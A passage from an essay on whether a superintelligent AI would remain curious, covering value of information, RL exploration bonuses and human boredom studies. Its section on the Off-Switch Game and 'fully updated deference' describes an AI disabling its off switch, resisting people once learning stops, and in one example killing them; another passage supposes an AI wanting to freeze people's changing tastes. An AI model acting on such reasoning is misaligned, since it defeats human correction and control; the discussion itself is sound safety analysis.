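Rothschild's shopkeeper, who settles on one price and stops experimenting, works in a market that stays the same. If customers' tastes change, what he learned goes out of date. Suppose a market switches at random between two conditions, on average once every ten years. A seller who finds out today which condition holds can be 91 per cent sure that it will hold in a year's time, but only 57 per cent sure that it will hold in ten years, little better than the 50 per cent he would have without finding out.

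*Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment* (Keller and Rady, 1999) studies a monopolist in this position. He doesn't know how much customers will buy at each price, the relationship changes at random times, and he wants the highest profit over an endless future. His optimal behaviour takes one of two very different forms. He either experiments in an extreme way and tracks the market well, or experiments moderately, tracks it poorly, and eventually becomes "trapped" into using only some of the actions open to him.

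The seller's best behaviour depends on how heavily they discount the future and how often the market switches. It changes discontinuously with both, so a small difference in patience or in the pace of change can separate a seller who experiments boldly from one who hardly experiments. A changing world is therefore not enough to keep an ideal learner exploring well. Even a seller who knows the market will change again may reasonably leave some prices untried forever.

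The way the world changes also affects what kind of learning is useful. Keskin and Zeevi (2015) designed pricing methods for sellers whose markets shift. When demand drifts smoothly, the seller keeps re-estimating it and gives less weight to older sales. When demand changes in bursts, the seller repeatedly tests whether a change has happened. In both cases the seller keeps learning for as long as the market keeps changing, but always about demand.

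A simple inspection rule shows how much learning of this sort is worthwhile. It is an illustration and doesn't come from these papers. Suppose an agent has a factory that works perfectly until something in its surroundings changes. Changes happen at random at a rate of k a year. After a change the factory loses L units a year until the agent notices and corrects the problem, and each check costs c. If the agent checks every T years, and T is short compared with the usual time between changes, the sum goes like this:

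1. The checks cost c/T a year.
2. The chance of a change between two checks is about kT, and on average the change goes unnoticed for half the interval. The expected loss is therefore kT × LT/2 per interval, or kLT/2 a year.
3. The total, c/T + kLT/2, is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives T = √(2c/(kL)).

Suppose a check costs 1 unit and an unnoticed change loses 100 units a year. If changes come once every 50 years on average (k = 0.02), the agent should check once a year. If they come once every 5,000 years (k = 0.0002), it should check once every ten years. Changes that are a hundred times rarer make checks only ten times rarer, so this sort of learning declines slowly. It stops only if change stops, or if the agent can no longer do anything about what it finds.

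Learning also stops being worthwhile if conditions change very fast. If they changed a thousand times a year, each correction would be out of date after about nine hours and would save about a tenth of a unit, less than a check uses. The agent would do better to choose a design that worked tolerably in all conditions and leave it alone.

Higher stakes justify more frequent checks, but the checks take up a smaller share of the agent's resources. If L were a million times larger, the agent should check a thousand times as often, roughly every nine hours when k is 0.02. The checks would use resources equal to a thousandth of 1 per cent of the yearly loss they guard against, down from 1 per cent. An agent that ran billions of factories could make an enormous number of checks and still use almost everything it owned for production.

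These inspections are monitoring, more like a caretaker's evening round than getting out of bed to investigate a strange noise. An inspection can still turn up something unfamiliar that needs proper investigation. How often that happens depends on whether the world keeps producing new kinds of trouble or only new instances of the old kinds. Weather, wear and radiation mostly cause familiar kinds. Living things and other thinking agents are more likely to cause new ones, but a mature superintelligence has no rival that could threaten it.

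The agent would also have some control over k. By the inspection rule, cutting the rate of change from 0.02 to 0.0002 reduces the yearly total from 2 units to 0.2, so the agent should spend up to 1.8 units a year to make the factory's surroundings that stable. It could move the factory somewhere quiet, shield it, or remove whatever kept disturbing it. A superintelligence may therefore have good reason to stop the world from changing, so a changing world may not keep it curious.

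### Doubt about success

An agent could also keep learning to make sure it had finished its task. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips. He argues that even after making them, a sensible Bayesian agent would "never assign exactly zero probability" to the hypothesis that it had failed, because its senses could be wrong. The philosopher John Danaher, who quotes the passage in a summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, adds that Bostrom imagines the AI building a huge computer to rule out ever more obscure ways it might have failed.

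How the agent handles its doubt depends on how its makers worded the goal. If the goal is at least a million paperclips, the easiest safeguard is to make extra ones, and it learns nothing by doing so. If the goal is exactly a million, it has to count them, because one extra would mean failure.

Suppose an agent wants only the right number of paperclips, and there is initially one chance in 100 that the number is wrong. If each recount has a 99 per cent chance of catching an error, then after five recounts that find nothing, the chance of an error is about one in a trillion. A sixth recount could still lower it, and because the agent wants nothing else, the recount uses nothing it would rather have kept. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, makes the same point about an agent with a goal of ten paperclips, for which becoming more certain is always more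 valuable than doing nothing.

Oddly, the agent with the modest goal has more reason to keep investigating than Yudkowsky's paperclip maker. The paperclip maker could turn the matter in a counting machine into more paperclips, so it stops counting once the information is worth less than those paperclips. An agent that needs only a million paperclips has no other use for the matter.

Recounting is even duller than a caretaker's round, but the agent may do more than recount. Suppose there is one chance in a billion that its memory is faulty in a way that makes every recount agree with the last. After four clean recounts, that fault is a bigger worry than an ordinary miscount, and further recounts can't make it less likely. The agent has to think of a new kind of test. It might study its own circuits, check the physics behind its sensors, or look for signs that it lives in a simulation. Then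 it would have to ask what else it had overlooked. These investigations come closer to scientific curiosity in their range of subjects than any inspection round does, although the agent would pursue them all for the sake of one number.

Several things would bring this to an end:

- **A deadline.** If the goal is to have a million paperclips at noon on Friday, nothing the agent learns on Saturday can help.
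- **A limit on the certainty it needs.** An agent that wants only to be 95 per cent sure can stop when it reaches that figure. Bostrom doubts that such a limit would make the AI safe, because it might reach 95 per cent by a method that people would find appalling. His objection concerns what the agent does on the way. It gives the agent no reason to keep checking afterwards.
- **Another use for its resources.** Suppose the agent also cares about leaving the planets intact, but only a billionth as much as it cares about the paperclips. It would not dismantle them all to remove one chance in a trillion of a miscount.
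- **Doubts that it cannot test.** If every possible observation would be the same whether or not it had failed, the agent remains uncertain, but no inquiry has any value.

Allowing a range of acceptable totals would not remove the reason to keep checking. An agent that must make between 800,000 and 1.5 million paperclips can aim for the middle so that a miscount matters less, but it could still be hallucinating the whole pile.

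The argument for endless checking works only if all of the agent's goals have limits. If even one goal could always absorb more resources, as a taste for cheesecake could, the checking would use up something the agent wanted. One participant in the reading group raised a weaker objection, that nobody would pay for such an indecisive machine's electricity. That may be true of early systems, but a mature superintelligence would pay for its own.

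### Unfinished reasoning

An agent can learn by thinking as well as by observing the world. Suppose the engineer's specification for the new process contains everything needed to work out its yield, but the calculation would take a computer a week. The manager already has the information, but in a form she can't use. If she thinks the process has an even chance of being good, the finished calculation is worth 10 units a tonne to her, the same as a test on real ore.

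An ideal Bayesian agent such as AIXI never gains anything in this way, because it already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Any agent that could exist has to choose what to work out. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of that choice and called its central quantity the value of computation (VOC). It has the same form as the value of information:

VOC(m) = E[maxₐ EUₘ(a)] − maxₐ EU(a) − cost(m)

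Here m is a computation, such as a week of simulation, and a is an available action. EU(a) is the agent's current estimate of the action's expected utility, and EUₘ(a) is its estimate after m. E is the average over the results the agent thinks m might give, and cost(m) is what the agent loses by spending time and energy on m. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of a chapter of Russell and Wefald's book *Do the Right Thing*, lists two kinds of computation that are not worth doing. One takes so long that the delay outweighs the gain, and the other can't change what the agent does.

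Working out the value of a computation is also a computation, so an agent that tried to do this perfectly would never start on anything else. An agent therefore has to use rough estimates, which can mislead it. If it considers only the next small step, it may abandon a line of thought whose first steps are valuable only together, as the first two runs of the 80 per cent test were for the manager.

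Good estimates save a lot of work. The chess computer Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Kasparov examined about three, but he chose them so well that he lost by only 3.5 games to 2.5. A superintelligence that chose as well as Kasparov and calculated as fast as Deep Blue might need very little thought to solve some problems.

Mathematics will never run out of questions, and a theorem, unlike a fact about a market, never goes out of date. But an endless supply of questions doesn't guarantee that the answers will be useful to a superintelligence. For example, about 40 digits of π are enough to calculate the circumference of the observable universe to within the width of an atom. Infinitely many digits follow, but an agent that builds bridges would gain nothing by calculating them.

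Even a small chance that an answer will be useful can justify studying a question when the stakes are large. Suppose a machine expects to make 10³⁰ paperclips, and a theorem has a one-in-a-billion chance of raising its output by one part in a trillion. The theorem is worth a billion paperclips on average. If a paperclip takes a gram of iron, the machine should be willing to use the equivalent of 1,000 tonnes of iron to prove it. It might therefore do far more pure mathematics than all human mathematicians have done, and much of that work would look like idle curiosity.

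The value of such theorems falls as the machine uses up its iron and its method approaches the physical limit. When the machine has 10²⁰ paperclips left to make, the same theorem is worth a tenth of a paperclip, and the machine should not prove it.

An agent that wanted mathematical knowledge for its own sake would always have more to find, provided it wanted mathematics in general. Bostrom describes an AI that turns the solar system into computing machinery to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Once it had a proof, that AI would be in the same position as the agent with a million paperclips, with nothing to do except check the proof again.

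### Uncertainty about its own goals

The agents discussed so far knew what they wanted. An AI might instead have the goal of doing whatever some person wants, without knowing exactly what that is. It would then have a reason to learn about the person, and perhaps to let her correct it.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper that Stuart Russell co-wrote, model this with a robot and a human who can switch it off. The robot has a plan that is worth U to the human, but it doesn't know U. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the human allows the plan when U is at least 0 and switches the robot off when U is below 0. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, so it compares three amounts:

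- Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U over the values the robot thinks possible.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], because the human blocks the plan whenever it would do harm.

Waiting is never worse for the robot than its other two options, because the robot learns from the human's decision whether U is positive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this reasoning is exactly analogous to the theorem that information never has negative expected value.

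Suppose the plan is worth either 3 or −1. The table gives the robot's expected payoff when it acts at once, when it asks a human who never makes a mistake, and when it asks one who makes the wrong decision one time in ten.

| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Acting at once | Asking a faultless human | Asking a human who errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.30 |
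| 0.75 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| 0.99 | 2.96 | 2.97 | 2.67 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.70 |

Asking the faultless human is worth half a unit when the robot has no idea whether the plan is good, a hundredth of a unit when it is 99 per cent sure, and nothing when it is certain. With the fallible human, the robot should stop asking once it is more than 75 per cent sure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge.

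The value of asking can fall very quickly as the robot learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve. If its best estimate of U is 1 and the standard deviation, or spread, of the curve is also 1, then by their formula asking a human who never makes mistakes is worth 0.083. Asking is worth about 0.004 if the standard deviation is 0.5, and about two millionths if it is 0.25. If each question took up human time worth 0.001, the robot would ask in the first two cases and act without asking in the third.

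A designer could try to prevent this by making the robot less sure of itself than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that such a robot is less useful, because it gives too little weight to what it has learned about the person it serves. The loss is greater when the robot has more plans to choose from, as a superintelligence would.

They also note an important limitation of the game: the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed elsewhere and then decide for itself. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bases an objection on this that it calls the "problem of fully updated deference". Scott Alexander explains the objection and reports Russell's reply in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022).

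Alexander imagines an AI that means to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It isn't sure which colour that is, so people tell it that it should let them switch it off, since they know. The AI asks them, they say red, and it kills them all and makes red paperclips. Once they have answered, they know nothing else that it wants to learn.

The example is deliberately silly, but the logic applies to any AI whose method of learning human wishes leads it to the wrong conclusion. Yudkowsky says that such an AI stops exploring and starts exploiting when "information value has dropped below cost of information", meaning that it no longer expects to find evidence that would settle its remaining doubts. Because the AI can foresee that it will eventually learn all it can from people and then act alone, it has a reason to resist them from the start.

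Russell replied that the objection rests on a misunderstanding of the proposal. The AI should begin with a broad prior over what people might want and narrow it gradually. While it still has something to learn, it will "choose cautious actions, ask permission, observe more". It could become certain of something terrible only if its makers had given the truth a probability of zero, as the makers of the paperclip machine did by allowing for only three colours. Russell also thinks that small mistakes would do little harm. If the AI's final view of human wishes were wrong by 0.1 per cent, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of what a perfect AI could give them, which is probably far more than they could get by themselves.

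He also responded to the idea that the AI would stop people from switching it off while it went on observing. If its observation were guaranteed to be harmless, nobody would need to stop it. Without that guarantee, the AI could not be sure that people would approve, so it should ask them first.

Astral Codex Ten takes the main question to be whether the AI could end up with a wrong picture of human wishes that no evidence would correct. Yudkowsky thinks that any learning rule people now know how to write down would lead to such a picture. He would also reject Russell's 0.1 per cent, because he thinks one missing value could spoil the future. Russell's reply is strong against the paperclip example, which depends on an absurd prior. It is less reassuring about a prior that is wrong in a way its makers haven't noticed, since even a perfect reasoner can keep a false belief for ever, as AIXI can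 with a dogmatic prior.

Russell and Yudkowsky are closer than they seem on how long the learning lasts. Like Yudkowsky, Russell expects the AI's beliefs to converge, and he accepts that an AI with no possibility of gaining further information could simply maximise its average estimate of what people want. They disagree about what the AI will believe when it stops asking, and about whether it will accept correction until then.

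An early system has good reason to learn about the world from people, even if it already knows what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that knew a person's wishes exactly could still make a disastrous choice if it lacked a fact she knew. A mature superintelligence would have less reason to listen, because it would rarely lack a fact that a person knew, apart from facts about that person.

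Those facts keep changing. People change their minds, and their children grow up wanting things that nobody wanted before. An AI that served the wishes of living people would have to keep learning about them for as long as people existed. By the inspection rule, it should check more often when their wishes change faster and when its mistakes matter more to them. Much of this would be monitoring, but people are also curious and invent new music, jokes and ambitions, so the AI would have to keep learning new things to understand these and serve people well.

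Like the factory owner, it would also have a reason to want less change, since people with fixed tastes are easier to satisfy. Whether it acted on that reason would depend on whether its makers had taught it that people's wish to keep changing was one of the wishes it should serve.

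## How exploration rises and falls in trained agents and in people

The refinery manager can work out what a test is worth because she knows which processes exist and what each might yield. Most machine learners start without such knowledge. A reinforcement learning program starts by acting more or less at random, then does more of whatever earned it reward. This works well when rewards are common, but in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* they are rare, and a player has to get past deadly obstacles to reach them. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) notes that a program pressing buttons at random finds the key in the game's first room only once every few hundred thousand steps, and leaves the room only once every few million.

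Designers therefore add a curiosity bonus, which is extra reward for new or surprising experience. The program tries to maximise

r = e + β·i

where e is the game's own reward, i is the bonus, and β is a number the designers choose to set how much the bonus counts. The bonus gives the program something to learn from before it has scored a single point. It works as a curiosity drive, because the program collects it whatever the discovery turns out to be worth. How long the drive lasts depends on how the designers define i.

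### Rewarding surprise and rewarding progress

One of Schmidhuber's 1991 designs gave a program a larger bonus the worse its world model predicted what came next. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts how quickly this caused problems in environments that contained randomness. A television showing static produces a new, unpredictable picture every moment, so a program rewarded for prediction errors has an incentive to keep watching it forever. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. Aslanides's entropy-seeking agents similarly stopped exploring when they found a source of random noise.

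Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove that for an agent with ideal predictions, average surprise has exactly two parts:

average surprise = information gain + noise

The noise is the randomness that would remain if the agent knew the world's rules perfectly. Suppose a coin may have any bias, with every bias equally likely. The first toss surprises the agent by 1 bit on average, of which 0.28 bits are information about the bias and 0.72 are noise. After 100 tosses, the next toss carries less than 0.01 bits of information and still about 0.72 bits of noise. An agent rewarded for surprise would keep tossing the coin because each toss would still earn most of the original reward, while one rewarded for information would have almost no reason to continue.

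Schmidhuber's remedy, also from 1991, was to reward learning progress. The program is rewarded for how much better its model predicts an event after learning from it than before. Static then brings no reward, because watching it doesn't improve the predictions. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he describes such a program as getting bored with what it can already predict, what seems likely to stay unpredictable, and subjects that would take more effort to learn than others.

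A machine with this bonus would lose interest in each subject as it mastered it, but it might also look for ways to find new ones. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, argues that an agent can be curious only about what it can sense, understand or act on. A person a thousand years ago could hardly have been curious about differential topology. If an agent's progress slows because its senses, memory or computing power are too limited, Csaky expects it to improve them, provided the improvement doesn't take too many resources. He offers this as a hypothesis for others to test. If he is right, a superintelligence that valued learning progress for its own sake would go on building better instruments for longer than one that needed them only to make paperclips.

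### The noisy TV in practice

The noisy TV began as a thought experiment, but Burda and colleagues observed the same problem in a trained agent. In their version of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game sometimes repeated the player's last button press at random. They gave one agent a bonus for failing to predict the next screen, and it ended up walking back and forth between two rooms. It could not predict whether its next step would cross the boundary, so it kept earning the bonus. It scored 400 points, while an agent with no bonus scored 2,497.

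Several of the same researchers put a noisy TV in a virtual maze for *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). The TV, which changed channels at random when the agent acted, slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

One attempted fix was to reward an agent only for surprises about things its actions could affect. This works if the agent can't affect the TV static, but it fails if the agent has a remote control, because its own button presses then produce the unpredictable pictures.

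These results matter to anyone hoping to build a "maximally curious" AI. A bonus for surprise would never run out in a world with any randomness, so it could keep a superintelligence investigating forever. But the superintelligence might spend that time on random events such as dice throws, which would keep surprising it without teaching it much.

### Bonuses that fade

Measuring learning progress takes a lot of computation, so Burda and colleagues looked for a bonus that needed less and that noise could not inflate. They gave the program a neural network with random, fixed settings, which turned each screen into an arbitrary list of numbers that was always the same for that screen. They trained a second network to predict the list and used its error as the bonus. The second network got better at screens like those it had seen often, so the bonus was large in new places and small in familiar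 ones.

Programs trained on this bonus alone, without the game's points, found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one found 21. They picked up keys and other objects because these led to new rooms. Their game scores rose for a time but did not stay high, since the programs had no incentive to repeat what had become familiar.

When Burda and colleagues combined the bonus with the game's points, the program averaged 8,152, above the human average of 4,753. After it had collected all the points it knew how to get reliably, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest this was because dangerous positions are hard to reach and so remained rare in its experience.

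The bonus in that design disappears as the game becomes familiar. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, consider this a fundamental limitation, because once a place stops being novel, the program has no encouragement to return, even if the place leads to something it hasn't yet learned. They therefore built a bonus that renews itself. Suppose the bonus for a place is 1/√n, where n is the number of visits. If n counts visits over the program's whole life, the bonus for a place it has visited a million times is a thousandth of the bonus for a new one. *Never Give Up* counts visits only within the current game, so every place is new again when the next game starts. A separate factor multiplies the bonus by up to five for places that are also unfamiliar from earlier games. This factor never falls below one, so the bonus doesn't vanish.

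But then the program would never stop exploring. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues solved this by training one network to follow 32 policies, each with a different β. Most were trained on both the bonus and the game's points, while one had a β of zero and was trained only on the points, but could still use what the others discovered.

The table compares average scores from the two papers on six games with rare rewards. *Never Give Up* trained on 35 billion frames, and the other programs on about 2 billion, so the last column doesn't measure the effect of the bonus alone.

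| Game | Average human | No bonus | Bonus for failing to predict the next screen | Random network bonus | *Never Give Up* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 4,753 | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 10,400 |
| *Pitfall!* | 6,464 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 8,400 |
| *Private Eye* | 69,571 | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 100,000 |
| *Venture* | 1,188 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,700 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,351 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 14,100 |
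| *Solaris* | 12,327 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 4,900 |

In *Pitfall!*, the *Never Give Up* program crossed 14 rooms before it received its first reward. According to the *'RL exploration' directory*, a reading list that the writer Gwern maintains, the same line of work led within the year to a successor, *Agent57*, which is described in its paper's subtitle as outperforming the human benchmark on Atari games.

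Whether a machine's curiosity bonus fades is therefore a design decision. Nothing in the experiments suggests that a bonus lasts longer or disappears in a more capable program, except because of how its designers defined it. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues say it would be useful if a program could stop exploring entirely once further exploration no longer improved its play, but that this isn't easy because the timing would have to match how fast the program learns.

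### Why limited agents benefit from a bonus

Satinder Singh, Jonathan Sorg, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto asked more generally what internal reward a designer should give an agent so that it does as well as possible by the designer's own standard. They found that if the agent has limited planning or memory, a reward that differs from the designer's goal, such as one with a bonus for exploring, can work better than the goal itself.

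A simple example, not taken from the paper, shows how this happens. An agent stands in a corridor, five squares from the left wall, with food ten squares to its right. It knows the layout but can plan only a certain number of steps ahead. If the food is farther away than that, all its plans look equally good and it steps left or right at random. A curiosity bonus makes it prefer the neighbouring square it has gone longest without visiting, so it walks steadily in one direction and turns round if it reaches the wall.

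| Steps the agent can plan ahead | Average steps to the food without a bonus | Average steps with a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 122 | 15 |
| 5 | 80 | 15 |
| 8 | 32 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

The bonus saves the most short-sighted agent more than 100 steps but doesn't help the agent that can plan ten steps ahead. A bonus large enough to outweigh the food would make that agent set off in the wrong direction half the time and take 15 steps on average instead of 10.

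Something similar happens when rewards are frequent enough that a program can learn what to do without an exploration bonus. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested their program on five such games, with mixed results. It scored 68,700 in *Beam Rider*, while the program they started from, which had no bonus, scored 188,200. Their program also did worse in *Breakout*, but somewhat better in *Q\*bert*.

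A superintelligence could plan much further ahead than any program in these experiments, so a bonus should help it less. But the benefit disappears only if the agent can see everything that matters, and no physical mind can work out every consequence of what it knows. A superintelligence might keep some rules of thumb, such as always investigating certain kinds of anomaly, because following them takes less computing than evaluating each case. It would have an instrumental reason to drop any rule that stopped saving effort.

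### Learning to explore without a bonus

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, 2020) tested whether ordinary training can produce well-judged exploration. They trained neural networks on many short games with two slot machines. In the best-known version, each game lasted 20 pulls, and each machine got a new win rate from 0 to 1 at the start of the game. A network's reward was its discounted winnings, so it earned nothing extra for information. Training adjusted the network's settings across games, but within a game only its memory changed.

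The best possible player of these games follows the Gittins index, and Mikulik and colleagues found that the trained networks' winnings were virtually indistinguishable from that player's. The networks tried both machines and then moved towards the better one. In illustrative runs, they also seemed to cope with games of 30 pulls, although they had trained only on games of 20.

The researchers also compared the networks' memory with that of the ideal player, which needs to remember only the number of wins and losses on each machine. They could translate those counts into a network's memory, and the memory back into counts, with actions that remained close to ideal. Different training runs varied at first and then converged on the same behaviour. Networks with too little memory could not do this.

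This is the clearest experimental support for the view that an AI can explore and then stop without a curiosity drive. Nothing in the network's training rewarded it for learning about the second machine, though its early pulls might look like curiosity to an observer.

The experiment is limited evidence about a superintelligence for two reasons. Each machine's win rate stayed the same throughout a game and came from the same range used in training, so the network had an accurate prior, which an agent entering an unfamiliar world might lack. The games were also so simple that the best player could learn nearly everything worth knowing in a few pulls. The experiment shows that reward alone can teach a network when to stop exploring, but not how soon a larger world would run out of useful discoveries.

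Designers can also change this kind of training to produce agents that are sensitive to risk, or that act differently when they recognise that they lack knowledge (*Beyond Bayes-optimality*, 2022). When an agent stops exploring may therefore depend on the attitudes to uncertainty it learned in training, as well as on what there is to learn.

### Exploration in language models

Most of today's AI agents are built around large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and whose parameters usually stay fixed after training. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, 2026) argues that these agents explore randomly rather than curiously. Asked to investigate a new material, such an agent may generate many varied hypotheses, test them in no particular order and record the failures. A curious agent would keep several competing hypotheses, predict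 the result of every possible experiment under each one, and run the experiment that would best tell them apart.

They propose four requirements for calling an agent curious. It must predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions, and keep what it learned after the current session ends. An agent that also chooses its own questions has a more open-ended form of curiosity.

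Amayuelas and colleagues base their case partly on the fact that a language model's settings don't change while it works. That can't be decisive, since the networks that Mikulik and colleagues trained also had fixed settings and explored almost perfectly by using their memory. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that a language model might do some of the necessary learning within its context, the text it is currently working with, but leave the question open. Their definition also excludes an agent that chooses its actions purely for the sake of its task. So a mature superintelligence that investigated only when the answer was useful for its task would not count as curious, however good it was at science.

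Elmoznino and colleagues tried using one model's in-context learning as a source of curiosity for another program. The first model is frozen, and it predicts the rest of a sequence of observations twice, once with a particular observation included and once with it hidden. The other program is rewarded for making that observation according to how much including it improves the predictions. If the outcome of each experiment doesn't depend on the one before, this reward approaches the true information gain as the sequence gets longer. In controlled tests that met this condition, the programs learned to explore optimally.

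The method is less accurate when each situation affects the next. Suppose the program already knows that a lift moves at random between neighbouring floors. Seeing which floor the lift is on still helps the program predict where it will be next, so the program keeps earning a little reward for looking. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward built from a limited number of the model's predictions can match information gain in every such world. A bonus designed to fade might therefore leave the agent with a small permanent interest in things that teach it nothing about how the world works.

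Gwern's reading list includes two 2025 papers on exploration in language models, Pan and colleagues' *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* and Jiang and colleagues' *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*. Meta-RL trains an agent on many different tasks, as Mikulik and colleagues did. The titles suggest that language models often explore too little by default and that practice on varied tasks can help. If so, they stop exploring for a different reason from the cheesecake eater, which stops because it knows that further tasting has almost nothing to offer.

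### Horizons and boredom in people

People, like the gambler, should explore more when they have more chances left to use what they find. Robert Wilson and colleagues designed a task in 2014 to test whether they do, and *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* (Geana, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) describes and reuses it. Players see four payouts from two slot machines, three from one and one from the other, and then get either one free choice or six.

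Suppose a player is sure that the machine she knows better pays 50 points. She thinks the other is equally likely to pay 38 or 58, an average of 48. With one choice left, she should take the 50. With six left, staying with the known machine earns 300 points. Trying the other machine once earns 48 on average, and using the better of the two for the remaining five choices earns an average of 54 each time, for a total of 318. The players in Wilson's task likewise chose the less familiar machine more often in longer games, even when it seemed to pay less.

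How much people explore thus depends partly on how useful the information will be, but they also have another motive. Geana and colleagues asked 25 students to predict numbers from a computer, with more points for closer guesses. In some games the numbers varied around a fixed average that the students could learn. In a second kind, any number from 0 to 100 was equally likely. In a third, the computer showed the answer before they guessed. The students found the games that showed the answer the most boring and the learnable games the least boring. Across the games, students were less bored when the gap between their guess and the number changed more from one round to the next, which Geana and colleagues used as a measure of learning.

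In another experiment, 20 students could leave a game whenever they liked and start a new one. No one stayed for all 100 rounds of any game. They stayed longest in the learnable games, even though the games that showed the answer gave the most points and the students earned up to $7 for doing well. They also left the random games, a kind of noisy TV, sooner than the learnable ones. In this respect people behave more like Schmidhuber's program that seeks learning progress than like the one that seeks surprise.

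Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, suggest that boredom is a signal of the value of exploring. In their model, an activity's full value is its expected reward plus its value of information, which they approximate as

value of information = gain × need

Gain is how much learning the result would improve the agent's choices, and need is how often the agent expects to use that improvement. Need is higher when more choices remain, which explains the results in Wilson's task. A mature superintelligence would have enormous need and very little gain, so its interest would depend on whether need grew faster than gain shrank.

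Their model also shows how boredom can build up. One machine always pays 1 point. The other starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 at random every round, whether or not anyone plays it. The agent's best estimate of the second machine stays at 0, but the chance that it now pays more than 1 rises from 25 per cent after two rounds to 31 per cent after four and 46 per cent after a hundred. Eventually the second machine is worth checking. If it turns out to be worse, the agent returns to the steady one and the process starts again. If the second machine never changed, the agent would need to check it only once. In this sense, an ideal agent would keep getting bored only as long as its alternatives kept changing or left something to discover.

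Human boredom doesn't follow this calculation exactly. In a third experiment, Geana and colleagues told students what they would be doing after a slot-machine task. Those who expected a more interesting activity found the machines more boring, and students who were more bored explored the machines more. They couldn't switch early, so the later activity should have made no difference to how they played. Geana and colleagues suggest that people may have acquired a general bias towards exploring because information is usually valuable in the real world. If so, people are a poor guide to how an agent that calculated the value of each inquiry would behave, but they are good evidence that evolution can produce a drive to explore even when the information has no use.

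### When curiosity is worth having

In a comment on Soares's *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Gwern compares curiosity to a kitten's play. For such a drive to emerge, he says, an agent needs novelty, a use for what it learns, memory and a long enough life. Too much novelty is as bad as too little, because nothing an agent learns is useful if its surroundings are too chaotic. Plants have no use for learning and are never curious, and Gwern thinks herbivores are not very curious either. The young are more curious than the old because they have longer to benefit from what they learn.

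Gwern says curiosity doesn't emerge if any of these conditions fails. A mature superintelligence would have a long life and an excellent memory, so novelty and usefulness would matter most. As it learned, it would find less that was both new and useful. But his list explains how curiosity first arises from learning. An AI could acquire the drive while it was still ignorant, and the list doesn't address whether it would then keep it.

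Gwern also argues that agents that pool their experience may need very little curiosity. Robots running copies of the same network can share everything each of them experiences, whereas an animal can pass on only a little of what it knows. The robots can also learn from simulations or from records of human behaviour, including the mistakes. He points out that even the crudest exploration method, usually doing what seems best and occasionally acting at random, works surprisingly well for reinforcement learners.

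A population could go further by using Thompson sampling. Each robot would draw a hypothesis and act on it without question until it succeeded or was destroyed, and the shared network would learn from the result. Gwern compares these robots to closed-minded fanatics. No robot would show any curiosity, but the population would explore very efficiently. This is an argument about what is possible, not an experimental result, but it means that nobody could judge a superintelligence's interest in the world by watching one of its machines.

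Sharing experience changes who explores, but it doesn't make exploration last forever. If a population of a billion robots gives a hypothesis one chance in a million of being true, about 1,000 of them will act on it at a time. When that chance falls to one in a trillion, probably none will.

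## Whether an agent would keep, remove or acquire a drive to be curious

The cheesecake eater doesn't miss learning once it stops. People do miss novelty, and a machine with similar feelings might go on investigating long after its findings had stopped being useful. Whether a mature superintelligence would have such feelings depends on the motives it starts with. If it never had a curiosity drive, it would have to add one. If it values its drive only because the drive helps with other goals, it might find something that serves those goals better. If it values discovery for its own sake, it has a reason to keep the drive. An agent capable of self-modification, meaning it can change its own motives, rules or code, would reason differently in each case.

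### Adding a drive

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. Someone suggests that it rebuild itself to pursue happiness, because it would then be happy. The AI accurately simulates this future self and sees that the future self would enjoy life and never want to change back, but would use some of its resources on being happy. If the AI could make a million cubes and the happy version would use a tenth of its resources on enjoyment, the happy version would make only 900,000, so the AI declines.

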